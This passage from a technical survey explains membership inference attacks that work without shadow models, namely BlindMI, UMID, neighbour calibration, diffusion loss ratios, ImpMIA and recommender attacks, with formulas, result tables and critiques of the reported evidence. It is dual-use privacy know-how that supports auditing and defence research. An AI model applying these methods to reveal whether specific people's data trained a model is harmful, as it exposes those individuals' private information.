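Here c is 0.76 on the first pass and 0.84 on the second. With 20 examples in each set, c is almost exactly halfway between the two averages. BlindMI is therefore close to k-means with one of the two centres tied to the made-up examples. The Gaussian similarity and the extra probabilities allow a curved boundary, but they don't provide per-example calibration, so an easy non-member with a score of 0.96 would have stayed in the batch with the members.

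### The one-class version and the version with no made-up examples

Hui and colleagues also tried a one-class classifier, which learns a boundary around 1,000 made-up examples and labels everything outside it a member. This version can judge a single example because it doesn't compare candidates with one another. However, it has no information about members, so it labels anything that differs from the made-up set a member, whatever the reason for the difference.

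The version without made-up examples first splits the pool roughly, either with k-means or similar clustering or by taking the 1,000 candidates with the lowest top probabilities as provisional non-members. It then tries moving candidates in both directions, keeps each move that doesn't reduce the distance, and updates the distance after each move it keeps. When a pass in both directions produces no moves, it labels the group with the higher average confidence as members.

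### How well BlindMI did

Hui and colleagues tested BlindMI on eight datasets. For each target they picked one of seven network designs at random, and they repeated each attack ten times with newly trained targets and shadow models. The pools held between 5,000 and 32,560 candidates, half of them members. The scores fall when members are rarer.

They report mainly the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × TPR / (precision + TPR)

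In a balanced pool, an attacker who calls every candidate a member has a precision of 50% and a TPR of 100%, for an F1 score of 66.7%. The baseline for F1 scores is therefore 66.7%, not 50%.

The table gives F1 scores for attackers who don't know the correct classes. Each shadow-model column shows the better of two attacks that use one shadow model. In the first column the shadow model's design and settings were a guess, and in the second they matched the target's.

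| Dataset | Shadow model, guessed design | Shadow model, same design | BlindMI, 20 made-up examples | BlindMI, no made-up examples | One-class version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census records | 40.6 | 56.4 | 64.2 | 62.7 | 52.6 |
| Retina images | 69.5 | 74.8 | 77.7 | 75.0 | 76.8 |
| Tissue images | 71.7 | 73.6 | 75.1 | 75.1 | 72.8 |
| Location records | 78.4 | 85.7 | 86.2 | 83.3 | 77.6 |
| Shopping records | 59.6 | 77.2 | 78.0 | 76.2 | 77.1 |
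| Hospital records | 76.8 | 83.4 | 85.5 | 80.7 | 81.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.1 | 93.2 | 93.9 | 92.1 | 90.6 |
| Bird photographs | 68.6 | 96.8 | 96.8 | 96.2 | 90.3 |

BlindMI beats the badly matched shadow models by more than 18 points on the shopping records and 28 on the bird photographs. Most of that lead comes from the mismatch. When the shadow model has the same design as the target, BlindMI is ahead by at most 3 points on every dataset except the census records, where neither attack reaches 66.7%. That is still a good result for an attacker with no shadow model, though these comparisons predate LiRA and use only one shadow model each.

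BlindMI also raises many false alarms, which the F1 scores don't show. On the retina images, it found 94.4% of the members with a precision of 66.2%, which means it also flagged about 48% of the non-members. It flagged about 49% of the non-members on the shopping records but only about 10% on CIFAR-100, where the target models overfit severely. The precision of the correctness attack implies that those models classified only about a third of new images correctly.

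Without the made-up examples, BlindMI loses only 0 to 4.8 points, so most of its success comes from comparing the candidates with one another. The starting split also matters. On CIFAR-100, a k-means split scored 82.9 on its own, and moving candidates between the two groups raised that to 87.7. Starting instead from the 1,000 candidates with the lowest confidence gave 92.1.

Knowing the correct classes improved BlindMI's score by at most 2.9 points. Replacing its Gaussian similarity measure with plain averages had a larger effect, lowering the score on the retina images from 77.7 to 71.8.

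BlindMI looks less dominant in a test by another group. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Purifier*, ran it against three undefended classifiers. It was 54.8% accurate on CIFAR-10, 69.8% on shopping records and 62.6% on photographs of faces. Another attack was more accurate on each dataset, with the widest gap on the faces, where the shadow-model attack from Salem and colleagues reached 75.0%.

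### Attacks on defended models

Hui and colleagues tested BlindMI against four defences, this time giving the correct classes to every attacker that could use them. MemGuard adjusts the target's probabilities to mislead an attack model, without changing the predicted class. Adversarial regularisation trains the target against a simulated attack. Mixup + MMD trains the target on blends of examples and penalises the distance between its outputs for training and validation data, the same kind of distance BlindMI measures. Differential privacy adds noise to the gradients during training.

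They plotted the results without giving numbers, and reported that BlindMI had the highest F1 score against the first three. Against differential privacy, BlindMI scored highest when the noise was weak or strong, but the correctness attack did better at intermediate noise levels. MemGuard has no effect on the correctness attack.

Hui and colleagues conclude from scores "over 60%" that BlindMI breaks these defences. This is weak evidence, because calling every candidate a member would score 66.7% in a balanced pool. They also tested only very mild differential privacy, with noise multipliers up to 0.01 according to the text and 0.1 in the plot. A meaningful privacy guarantee usually needs a multiplier closer to 1.

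Yang and colleagues give BlindMI's accuracy against similar defences, without the mixup step and without differential privacy. Guessing would score 50%.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | Shopping records | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 69.8% | 62.6% |
| MemGuard | 52.0% | 61.4% | 62.7% |
| Adversarial regularisation | 53.5% | 57.4% | 66.2% |
| MMD | 58.9% | 66.6% | 63.6% |
| Purifier | 50.6% | 51.0% | 50.0% |

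MemGuard did not affect the attack on the face images, and two other defences made the attack more accurate. Adversarial regularisation lowered the face classifier's accuracy on new images from 77.7% to 68.3% but left its training accuracy at 99%, so the gap between them grew. MMD had the same effect on CIFAR-10.

Purifier, Yang and colleagues' own defence, rewrites the probabilities to look like those of non-members and changes the predicted class for some members. With Purifier in place, BlindMI did almost no better than guessing. The defence lowered test accuracy by about 1 point or less, but it made answering a query take 18 times as long.

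### Gibberish as a reference for image and audio models

*Membership Inference for Contrastive Pre-training Models with Text-only PII Queries* applies the idea to models that match text with images (CLIP) or with sound (CLAP). Such a model has one encoder that turns text into a vector and another that does the same for images or sound. Training makes the vectors of matching pairs more similar. The attack, UMID, tests whether any training pair contained a particular person's name or description. It sends the model only text, so auditors don't have to submit anyone's face or voice.

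UMID starts from random noise and adjusts it, step by step, until the image encoder's vector for it points as nearly as possible in the same direction as the text's vector. It does this 100 times from different starting noise, with 1,000 steps each time. This requires access to the model's gradients. The 100 final vectors v_i, with average v̄, give two metrics:

S = (1/n) Σ v_t · v_i

D² = (1/n) Σ ‖v_i − v̄‖²

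v_t is the text's vector and n is the number of runs. S measures how well the final images match the text, and D² how much they differ from one another. For a name in the training set, the developers expect a high S and a low D², because the runs should all end up near what the model learned for that name.

UMID uses 100 strings of random characters as its known non-members and trains four anomaly detectors on both metrics for these strings. The first compares how crowded the area around a point is with how crowded the areas around its neighbours are. The second counts how many random cuts it takes to isolate the point. The third draws a boundary around the random strings, as in BlindMI's one-class version. The fourth is a network that learns to compress and rebuild the random strings' metrics and does badly on anything else. If at least three detectors flag a name as unusual, UMID classifies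 it as a member.

The tests of UMID used target models trained for the purpose, so the members were known. The image models were trained on captioned pictures that included 100 celebrities, and another 100 were held out. The speech tests used two collections. In one of them, CommonVoice, half of the 3,000 speakers were members. The table compares UMID's accuracy using only text with that of the best other attack tested, which had real images or recordings of the person.

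| Target | Images or clips per person | UMID | Best other attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 1 | 91.7% | 71.3% |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 75 | 90.3% | 72.2% |
| CLIP, larger ResNet-50 | 1 | 93.6% | 72.3% |
| CLIP, larger ResNet-50 | 75 | 94.6% | 73.2% |
| CLIP, vision transformer | 1 | 68.4% | 69.1% |
| CLIP, vision transformer | 75 | 69.5% | 70.1% |
| CLAP, LibriSpeech | 1 | 91.3% | 87.9% |
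| CLAP, LibriSpeech | 50 | 93.1% | 88.2% |
| CLAP, CommonVoice | 1 | 81.8% | 74.4% |
| CLAP, CommonVoice | 50 | 82.3% | 75.6% |

These results are strong except on the vision transformer, where another attack was slightly better. In a separate test on a pool of celebrities, 10% of whom were members, UMID found 90% of the members at an FPR of 3.2%, so about three in four of the names it flagged would be members.

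Some of the figures need care. For the larger ResNet, the reported precision and TPR imply accuracies 2 or 3 points lower than those in the table. The developers also report about 0.6 seconds per query, which is hard to reconcile with 100,000 optimisation steps through an image network. The audio results aren't a second confirmation, because *Gibberish is All You Need for Membership Inference Detection* (Cheng, Ding and colleagues, 2025) had already reported the same results for an earlier version of the method.

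UMID was also about as accurate when the training data had 75 photographs of a person as when it had one, which is odd. If UMID were detecting the model's memory of a face, more photographs should strengthen that memory and raise accuracy. UMID may mostly be detecting whether the name was in the text encoder's training data.

### Do made-up examples behave like real non-members?

Made-up examples can mislead an attacker if the target's confidence on them differs from its confidence on real non-members. If it is lower, the attack will tend to separate natural inputs from unnatural ones and flag ordinary non-members as members. If it is higher, the cut-off will be too high and the attack will miss members, as happened with the hospital records.

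Hui and colleagues checked this on the retina images by measuring the MMD between each made-up set and real non-members. For comparison, they also measured it for the training set.

| Compared with real non-members | MMD | BlindMI's F1 score with 20 of these |
|---|---|---|
| Edge-filtered images | 0.194 | 77.7 |
| Tissue images (another domain) | 0.225 | 77.9 |
| Images with added noise | 0.438 | 77.5 |
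| Training images | 1.864 | not applicable |
| Random images | 3.024 | 75.5 |

The first three kinds are much closer to real non-members than the training images are, while random images, the kind Salem and colleagues used, are further away. Yet BlindMI scored only about 2 points lower with random images, slightly above the 75.0 it got with no made-up examples. It can tolerate a poor reference set because it also relies on the candidates. The one-class version relies on the reference set alone, and with 20 examples its score ranged from 64.9 to 72.9 depending on how Hui and colleagues made them.

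This check covers one dataset, and an attacker couldn't repeat it without real non-members to compare against. Other networks may behave differently. Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting (2021), in *To Trust or Not To Trust Prediction Scores for Membership Inference Attacks*, showed that classifiers are often extremely confident about inputs unrelated to their training data. They set thresholds with a shadow model and then tested images that were certainly non-members. Attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers flagged more than a third of the images from a similar collection as members. A dog breed classifier gave some cat photographs an average top probability of 0.997, and the attack flagged them as members too. The attacks also often flagged generated images, images with shuffled pixels and especially images with enlarged pixel values.

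Hintersdorf and colleagues also give a mathematical reason. Many networks use units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. In such a network, multiplying almost any input by a large enough number pushes the highest probability towards 1. This might explain the failure on hospital records. Choosing each entry by coin toss makes about half of them ones, and a real patient's record probably has far fewer, so the random records would act like scaled-up inputs.

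They didn't test BlindMI or a cut-off set using random inputs, but their results mean an attacker can't assume that a model will have low confidence on nonsense inputs. For one of their networks, label smoothing made false alarms on shuffled pixels more common in some training runs and less common in others, so a check on one target may not hold even for a retrained copy.

More realistic made-up examples don't necessarily solve the problem. Naseh and Mireshghallah (2025), in *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations*, found that attacks on language models tend to label machine-written text as training data, even when a different model wrote it. A threshold based on such text would be too strict and miss real members.

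UMID faces a version of the first problem, since a real name differs from a string of symbols whether or not the model was trained on it. The best evidence against this worry comes from the held-out celebrities, who also had real names. If UMID only separated real names from gibberish, it would have flagged all of them, but its precision and TPR on the ResNet models imply that it flagged about 15%. The figure is about 26% on the vision transformer and 29% on CommonVoice, where the text is a whole description of a speaker and looks even less like gibberish.

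The test conditions may have helped, because a model trained on a small collection of captions may have learned little about unfamiliar names. Training data drawn from much of the web will contain most first names and surnames many times, even if it doesn't include a particular person. UMID's developers avoided public models because nobody can be sure who is in their training data, so they have no results for models trained on web data at this scale.

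They also offer a proof that members and non-members separate, but it assumes that a non-member's vector points in no particular direction. To support this assumption, they show that non-members' vectors have cosines near zero with random vectors. That would be true of any vector, including a member's, in a space with hundreds of dimensions.

A more useful test replaced the symbols with invented names such as "Karinix" and "Zylotrax". The developers did this to get past filters that block gibberish, but it also makes the reference set more like real names. Accuracy fell by only 1.2 to 1.8 points in a version of UMID that also had one real image or recording of each person. Cheng and colleagues had proposed complete fictional profiles, with an occupation and a home town, but they report no results for them.

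## Correcting for easy and hard examples using the target model alone

With clustering or synthetic non-members, an easy non-member still looks like a member, because neither method estimates μ_out, the average score an example gets from models that did not train on it. Rita and colleagues estimate μ_out from the target model itself by querying it with examples similar to the candidate.

The idea comes from work on text. Mattern, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison*, made 100 near-copies of each candidate text, using a second language model to replace one word in each. They then subtracted the near-copies' average loss from the candidate's loss:

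score = L(x) − (1/n) Σ L(x̃_j)

A text and its near-copies should be about equally easy to predict. If the target's loss is much lower on the original, the target has probably trained on it. In a test with news summaries and a small fine-tuned model, this comparison identified 8.3% of the members at an FPR of 1%. Using the loss alone identified 3.5%, and using a shadow model trained on data from the same source identified 18.9%.

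### Replacing many models with many images

Rita and colleagues apply the idea to image classifiers by changing one part of offline LiRA. Instead of running one image through many shadow models, their attack runs n similar images, or neighbours, through the target and takes the mean and variance of the scores:

μ̂_out = (1/n) Σ s(x̃_j)

σ̂²_out = (1/n) Σ (s(x̃_j) − μ̂_out)²

Here s is the logit-scaled confidence and x̃_j is the j-th neighbour. The attacker then puts these two estimates into offline LiRA's formula, where a Λ close to 1 again suggests that the example is a member.

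Without training anything, the attacker can separate the sharp photograph of a ship and the blurry one of a frog from the earlier example, which both score 4.6 on the target. If four similar photographs of ships score 3.4, 4.3, 4.9 and 5.4, their mean is 4.5 and their standard deviation is 0.75, so Λ is about 0.55 and the ship's score is unremarkable. If four similar blurry frogs score −1.6, −0.4, 0.5 and 1.9, their mean is 0.1 and their standard deviation is 1.28, so Λ is above 0.999 and the frog's score is unusually high.

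LiRA's variance measures how much one image's score changes from model to model, but its substitute, σ̂²_out, measures how much scores change from image to image within one model. The two need not be similar in size. If scores vary more across the neighbours than they would across shadow models, a memorised image stands out less than it should.

### Neighbours that are too near or too far

The method assumes that the target's score changes smoothly from one image to a similar one. A neighbour that is too different from the candidate is a poor guide to the candidate's difficulty. A neighbour can also be too similar, because when the target has memorised an image, its confidence also rises on near-copies of that image. The attacker then mistakes the effect of training for ordinary easiness. If the four frogs above were near-copies of the candidate and scored 3.8, 4.1, 4.4 and 4.9, Λ would fall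 from above 0.999 to 0.77.

Rita and colleagues show this by using Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, to make variations of a training image. The generator adds noise to the image and then removes the noise, and a "strength" setting between 0 and 1 controls how much the result can differ from the original. At a strength of 0.45, the target's scores on the variations resembled those of models trained on the image, but at 0.75 they were closer to those of models that hadn't been trained on it.

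The best distance also depends on the image. One that the model can hardly memorise scores about the same whether or not it was in the training set, so close neighbours do no harm. One that the model memorises easily needs neighbours further away. An attacker can't tell these cases apart without membership labels, and Rita and colleagues found no rule for choosing the distance. They keep neighbours within a rough range in one of two ways:

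- **Similar test images.** The attacker takes images of the candidate's class from a held-out test set and ranks them by similarity, using CLIP's image encoder. The similarity is an average over 18 shifted or flipped versions of each pair.
- **Generated images.** The attacker has Stable Diffusion produce variations at strengths between 0.55 and 0.85, sometimes with a short prompt such as "A dog".

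An unlabelled candidate pool is a poor substitute for the held-out test set, because some of the neighbours would be members with raised scores.

A near-copy in the training set causes a further difficulty. *What Really is a Member?*, a 2025 paper on poisoning membership tests, argues that a high membership score is evidence that the model trained on something close to the example, not necessarily on the example itself. Comparing a candidate with its neighbours can't fully resolve this, because a non-member can stand out from most of its neighbours if the model trained on a near-copy of it.

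### How much of LiRA's performance the neighbours recover

Rita and colleagues trained 64 models for each of nine combinations of dataset and training method. They picked 500 test examples, called canaries, and put each one in the training sets of half the models. For comparison, they used each canary's loss, the standard score in one-run audits. In these audits, described in *Detectability without Interference* (2026), the auditor flips a coin to decide whether to include each canary, trains a single model and ranks the canaries by their loss.

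Some models had no defence. Others used RelaxLoss, which keeps the training loss from falling too far, or DP-SGD, which limits each example's effect on the gradients and adds noise. The table gives the TPR at an FPR of 0.1%.

| Training | Dataset | Loss only | Similar test images | Generated images | Generated images, early checkpoint | LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | CIFAR-10 | 23.4% | 78.9% | 82.6% | 85.0% | 97.0% |
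| No defence | CIFAR-100 | 99.3% | 74.9% | 95.9% | 99.0% | 99.7% |
| No defence | CINIC-10 | 22.9% | 65.2% | 70.8% | 79.1% | 91.3% |
| RelaxLoss | CIFAR-10 | 1.1% | 20.2% | 20.0% | 21.5% | 69.2% |
| RelaxLoss | CIFAR-100 | 72.7% | 62.0% | 86.6% | 84.6% | 98.3% |
| RelaxLoss | CINIC-10 | 11.0% | 34.2% | 57.1% | 53.7% | 78.5% |
| DP-SGD | CIFAR-10 | 0.65% | 0.53% | 1.97% | 2.51% | 12.21% |
| DP-SGD | CIFAR-100 | 2.19% | 0.83% | 2.18% | 4.43% | 13.89% |
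| DP-SGD | CINIC-10 | 0.33% | 0.19% | 1.13% | 1.80% | 4.43% |

On undefended CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10 models, either kind of neighbour closed most of the gap between the plain loss and LiRA. But similar test images did worse than the plain loss in five of the nine settings, including all three with DP-SGD. They improved the overall ranking of canaries under DP-SGD, though not the top of the ranking, which is the part this measure covers. Generated images did better than the plain loss in seven settings, tied in one and did worse in one. LiRA stayed well ahead against both defences.

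The early-checkpoint variant scores the neighbours on a copy of the target saved early in training, before it has memorised much, and scores the candidate on the finished model. This reduces the harm done by closer neighbours. The variant helped in seven settings and hurt slightly in two, both of which used RelaxLoss. Developers who audit their own models can simply save such copies during training, but an outside attacker rarely has them.

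Rita and colleagues also gave every canary a wrong label before training to increase memorisation. This makes the test much easier, because a model can fit a frog labelled "ship" only by memorising it. With correct labels, Carlini and colleagues' loss attack on CIFAR-10 found none of the members at the same FPR, and offline LiRA found 7.1%. Here the loss attack found 23.4% and offline LiRA found 97.0%. The target models differ too, but the wrong labels probably explain most of the gap.

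Wrong labels also remove most of the easy non-members, which are the main reason for per-example calibration. A model that hasn't trained on the mislabelled frog will rarely be confident that it's a ship. So the table shows that neighbours help to find strongly memorised outliers, but not how well they work on ordinary training images. If an image is correctly labelled but unusual, its closest neighbours may all be easier than it is, and its score wouldn't stand out even if the model had memorised it. Auditors don't have to flip labels. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) kept the canaries' correct labels, because wrong ones can only make the model less accurate.

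The figures for generated images are also somewhat optimistic, because Rita and colleagues made two choices that require knowing which examples are members. They tried 36 combinations of generator settings and report the highest score, and they chose the early checkpoint by how much it leaked.

### Comparing an image with itself

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, allow a form of calibration that needs no neighbours. During training, the developer adds noise to each image and the model learns to predict the noise, so one image has a separate loss at every noise level. Joseph and Hoshen (2026), in *Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models*, found that an image's difficulty affects its loss across a wide range of noise levels, while memorisation lowers the loss mostly within a narrower range. They therefore compare the loss at one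 noise level t with the losses on either side:

r = ℓ(t) − ½ [ℓ(t − Δ) + ℓ(t + Δ)]

where ℓ is the logarithm of the loss. If difficulty multiplies all three losses by the same factor, the factor becomes the same added constant in each logarithm and cancels out. A strongly negative r suggests a member.

Suppose an easy non-member has losses of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 at the three noise levels, and a hard member has 0.05, 0.08 and 0.20. The member's middle loss is four times as high, so a loss threshold set between the two would get both wrong. But r is 0 for the non-member and −0.22 for the member. The logarithm is essential, because the attack did worse than a plain loss threshold when Joseph and Hoshen used the raw losses instead.

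Their attack found 62.3% of the members at an FPR of 1% on a CIFAR-10 model, compared with 30.9% for the best of the other attacks and 7.4% for the plain loss. That model was trained about 4,000 times on each of its 25,000 images. On two models with 50,000 training images each, the new attack found 12.3% and 9.6%, about twice as many as the next best. For a Stable Diffusion model fine-tuned on a few hundred Pokémon pictures, an older attack did better, with 61.3% against 55.8%. Joseph and Hoshen suggest that the pictures are too alike in difficulty for calibration to help much.

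An attacker can compute r from the target alone, but Joseph and Hoshen chose t using a separate set of images whose membership they knew. The best t also depends on which quantity the developer trained the model to predict. The attacker needs access to the model's predictions at chosen noise levels, which a service that returns only finished images doesn't provide.

If the developer fine-tuned a public model, the attacker can use that model as an even better reference. Joseph and Hoshen subtracted the original Stable Diffusion's log-loss on each image from the fine-tuned model's and identified between 96.6% and 99.8% of the members at an FPR of 1%, across three datasets. The original model acts as a shadow model that someone else has already trained. This comparison can expose only the fine-tuning data.

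### Rebuilding the model's weights from the candidates

ImpMIA, the white-box attack by Golbari and colleagues, relies on a mathematical link between a trained model's parameters and the gradients of its training examples, and doesn't estimate μ_out.

The link is easiest to derive for a classifier with two classes and weight decay, a common training setting that penalises large parameters. Training then minimises

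Σ ℓ_i + (w/2) ‖θ‖²

where θ is the list of all the parameters, ℓ_i is the loss on training example i, and w sets the strength of the penalty. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

wθ = −Σ ∇ℓ_i

The loss depends on the parameters through the margin m_i, which is the model's raw score for the correct class minus its raw score for the other class. In terms of the margin, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−m_i)), and its slope is −(1 − p_i), where p_i is the confidence in the correct class. Substituting this gives

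θ = Σ λ_i g_i, where g_i = ∇m_i and λ_i = (1 − p_i) / w

The parameters are a weighted sum of the training examples' margin gradients, so non-members have no term in the sum. With more than two classes, Golbari and colleagues define the margin against the highest-scoring wrong class, which makes the equation approximate.

A similar equation holds without weight decay. Once a network classifies all its training examples correctly, further training mostly makes its parameters larger, and earlier theoretical work showed that their direction approaches a solution of this problem:

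minimise ½ ‖θ‖² subject to m_i(θ) ≥ 1 for every training example

The conditions for a solution (the KKT conditions) again include θ = Σ λ_i g_i. They also require every λ_i to be at least zero, and to be exactly zero unless the example's margin is 1, the smallest allowed. The proof covers only training in very small steps, and only networks whose outputs scale by c^L, for some fixed L, when all the parameters are scaled by c. Golbari and colleagues' target networks don't strictly meet these assumptions, so the theory motivates the attack but the evidence for it comes from experiments. Turning off weight decay made little difference to the attack.

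In both versions, the largest coefficients belong to the members that the model only just fits, those closest to the decision boundary. A loss attack instead treats the lowest losses as the best evidence of membership, so it can misclassify an easy non-member as a member. An easy non-member is not a term in this sum. However, an easy member, with p_i close to 1, has a coefficient close to zero, so ImpMIA can hardly detect it.

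### Solving for the coefficients

The attacker knows θ and can compute g_i for every candidate if they know the candidate's correct class. Only the coefficients are missing. Putting the gradients of all the candidates side by side in a matrix A gives

Aλ = θ

An 18-layer network has about 11 million parameters, so a pool of 80,000 candidates gives about 11 million equations with 80,000 unknowns. If the equation held exactly, the pool contained the whole training set, and no candidate's gradient were a linear combination of the others, the only solution would give every non-member a coefficient of zero.

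In practice the equation holds only roughly, and A would have about 900 billion entries. Golbari and colleagues therefore solve it in pieces:

1. They discard candidates that the target misclassifies, since most members are classified correctly, and add a mirrored copy of each remaining image.
2. They divide the parameters into blocks of about 150,000, keeping parameters from the same layer together.
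3. For each block b, they look for coefficients that make the weighted sum of gradients point in the same direction as the parameters, by minimising 1 − cos(A_b λ_b, θ_b). Two added penalties discourage negative coefficients and large coefficients on examples far from the decision boundary.
4. They combine each candidate's coefficients across blocks, using an average that ignores extreme values and a measure of how consistent the coefficients are.
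5. They make small adjustments to the scores based on each example's margin and the difficulty of its class.

Splitting the problem into blocks saves memory and makes the scores more reliable. A non-member may get a large coefficient in one block by chance, but it is unlikely to get one in most blocks. The final adjustments help only a little, raising the TPR at an FPR of zero from 1.23% to 1.41% on CIFAR-10.

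### ImpMIA's results

Golbari and colleagues compared ImpMIA with seven other attacks in a setting where the attacker has no matching data and doesn't know the training settings or the share of members. Attack-P uses the same loss threshold for every example, while Attack-R, LiRA and RMIA use 256 shadow models. The self-influence attack estimates how much training on an example changed the loss on that example. TPRs are measured at an FPR of 0.01%.

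| Attack | CIFAR-10 AUC | CIFAR-10 TPR | CIFAR-100 AUC | CIFAR-100 TPR | CINIC-10 AUC | CINIC-10 TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-P | 0.76 | 0.02% | 0.89 | 0.01% | 0.83 | 0.01% |
| Attack-R | 0.74 | 0.23% | 0.95 | 0.52% | 0.83 | 0.31% |
| LiRA | 0.80 | 0.55% | 0.96 | 7.90% | 0.88 | 2.27% |
| RMIA | 0.80 | 0.19% | 0.97 | 6.73% | 0.87 | 0.15% |
| Gradient norm of the loss | 0.81 | 0.11% | 0.93 | 0.10% | 0.85 | 0.09% |
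| Gradient norm of the margin | 0.72 | 0.02% | 0.81 | 0.02% | 0.77 | 0.03% |
| Self-influence | 0.80 | 0.05% | 0.92 | 0.01% | 0.85 | 0.01% |
| ImpMIA | 0.81 | 2.76% | 0.95 | 14.86% | 0.87 | 5.32% |

On CIFAR-10, ImpMIA has no better an AUC than the gradient norm of the loss, which takes one gradient per image and no optimisation. But at the low FPR, ImpMIA finds 25 times as many members, about 690 of the 25,000 compared with about 28 for the gradient norm, with about five false alarms in each case. When no false alarms were allowed, ImpMIA also had a higher TPR than every other attack, at 1.41% on CIFAR-10, 5.26% on CIFAR-100 and 2.47% on CINIC-10.

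### What was in the pool

The AUCs in that table are hard to interpret because of how Golbari and colleagues built the pools. Each pool had 80,000 images. The 25,000 members and 5,000 of the non-members came from the target's dataset, and the other 50,000 non-members came from other datasets. An attacker who recognised the source of every image and labelled those 30,000 as members would have an AUC of about 0.95 without learning anything about membership.

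Golbari and colleagues explain the gradient norm's high AUC this way, since the target has low confidence in images from elsewhere. The TPR also fits this explanation. Images from the target's own dataset include five members for every non-member, so picking them at random would find about 28 members before making five or six mistakes, and the gradient norm found the same number. ImpMIA found 690 members, too many to come from recognising the source alone.

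Their tests in which every image came from one source confirm this. These pools held 50,000 images, half of them members, and the shadow-model attacks also had the right training settings. The table compares the two setups on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | AUC, mixed pool | AUC, one source | TPR at 0.01% FPR, mixed pool | TPR at 0.01% FPR, one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm of the loss | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.11% | 0.01% |
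| LiRA | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.55% | 5.28% |
| ImpMIA | 0.81 | 0.71 | 2.76% | 1.48% |

With one source, the gradient norm does no better than guessing at the low FPR. ImpMIA still finds about 370 members with only two false positives, but LiRA finds more than three times as many. LiRA also beats ImpMIA on CIFAR-100 (24.26% to 9.66%) and CINIC-10 (7.59% to 3.67%). ImpMIA therefore has an advantage only over attackers who can't imitate the target's training.

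The pools also contained the target's whole training set, which suits an attack that tries to rebuild the parameters from the candidates. When members are missing, the other candidates' gradients have to make up for the missing gradients, and non-members can receive large coefficients. Golbari and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by reducing the share of the training set in the pool and scoring a random 8,000 candidates.

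| Share of the training set in the pool | 100% | 50% | 25% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| TPR at 0.1% FPR | 6.80% | 5.34% | 3.49% | 3.01% |
| TPR at 0% FPR | 2.26% | 1.61% | 0.96% | 0.94% |

When the candidates included only 10% of the training set, ImpMIA found 3.01% of the members at an FPR of 0.1%, and LiRA found 2.98%. LiRA did slightly better with no false alarms (1.20%) and had a higher AUC (0.80). That is a respectable result for an attack without shadow models, but many attackers, such as a patient with one scan or an author with a few books, have far less than a tenth of a large model's training set. ImpMIA is better suited to someone who suspects that a developer used part of a known collection and wants to know which part. Extra non-members seem to hurt the attack less than missing members do. With 250,000 candidates, ImpMIA still found 3.00%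 of the members at an FPR of 0.01%.

ImpMIA took 12 to 16 hours on one Nvidia H200 processor, compared with about 48 hours for training 256 shadow models. It still needs a lot of computation, and its gradient matrix grows with both the model and the pool. Golbari and colleagues also chose the attack's settings by training five target models of their own and checking which settings found the most members. An attacker with no labels would have to reuse those settings and hope they suit the new target. The settings did carry over from the 18-layer network to two other designs, where ImpMIA found 1.59% and 1.80% of the members at an FPR of 0.01%, compared with 0.62% and 1.02% for LiRA.

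### Recommender systems

Some services hand the attacker a reference point directly. Chi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Shadow-Free Membership Inference Attacks*, studied systems that recommend films or products, where a member is a user whose history was in the training data. The attacker opens an empty account and records what the system recommends to it, which is usually a list of popular items. The attacker then compares two distances for the target user:

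α₁ = ‖v_p − v_t‖ and α₂ = ‖v_x − v_t‖

The vector v_p is the average of the popular items' feature vectors, and v_t and v_x are the same averages for the user's recommendations and history. If α₁ is larger than α₂, the recommendations are closer to the user's history than to the popular items, and the attacker calls the user a member. This comparison sets a separate standard for each user, so the attacker doesn't have to choose a threshold. But the attacker does need a separate dataset of ratings to work out the items' feature vectors.

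Across five recommender systems trained on film ratings, the attack was between 79% and 99% accurate, with false positive rates of 2.5% to 5.9%. On two shopping datasets, it had no false positives but found as few as 21% of the members. False positives were rare largely because the test systems gave personal recommendations to members and the most popular items to non-members, so the attack mostly had to detect which kind of list a user received. In a real service, someone whose data the developer left out of training may still get personal recommendations.

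The same group removed this shortcut a year later. Chi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference Recommendation based Membership Inference Attack against Hybrid-based Recommender Systems*, attacked systems that use one algorithm for everybody and can personalise from details such as age and occupation. The attacker queries the system twice, once with the user's details and history and once with the details alone. The second list, with average vector v_r, replaces the popular items:

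ρ = ‖v_t − v_x‖ / ‖v_t − v_r‖

A ratio below 1 means "member". Accuracy ranged from 75% to 93% across two systems and two sets of film ratings.

The fixed cut-off of 1 was less accurate than ρ allowed. In one test it gave 84% accuracy, yet ranking the users by ρ found 97.8% of the members at an FPR of 1%. In a balanced pool, a cut-off at that point would have been about 98% accurate. The attackers had a good per-user reference, but they couldn't find the right cut-off without membership labels.

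## What the attacks achieve on language models

A language model predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it, so the text itself contains the correct answers, and anyone who can see the model's token probabilities can compute the loss. But one text usually affects a language model much less than one image affects a small classifier, and membership is harder to define for natural language.

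### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Developers first pretrain a language model on a huge general collection of text. Many then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller collection chosen for a particular purpose.

Pretraining leaves only faint traces of individual texts. Golbari and colleagues trained their image classifiers for 400 passes over 25,000 images, while a language model developer typically makes one pass, or a few, over as many as trillions of tokens. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) notes that repetition and near-copies also make it less clear what counts as a member. If dozens of websites print the same news agency story and the developer leaves out one site's copy, that copy is formally a non-member, even though the model trained on almost exactly the same words. *Neural Breadcrumbs* (Makhija, Arivazhagan and colleagues,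 2026) reports that even after duplicates are removed, held-out texts from Wikipedia, arXiv and PubMed Central share on average over 30% of their seven-word sequences with the training data.

Fine-tuning is closer to the conditions in which attacks on image classifiers do well. The training set may have only a few thousand texts, and developers often train on it several times.

### Metrics from token probabilities

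Four metrics need no shadow model, and Wu and Cao (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models*, review most of them. The simplest is the average loss over a text's N tokens:

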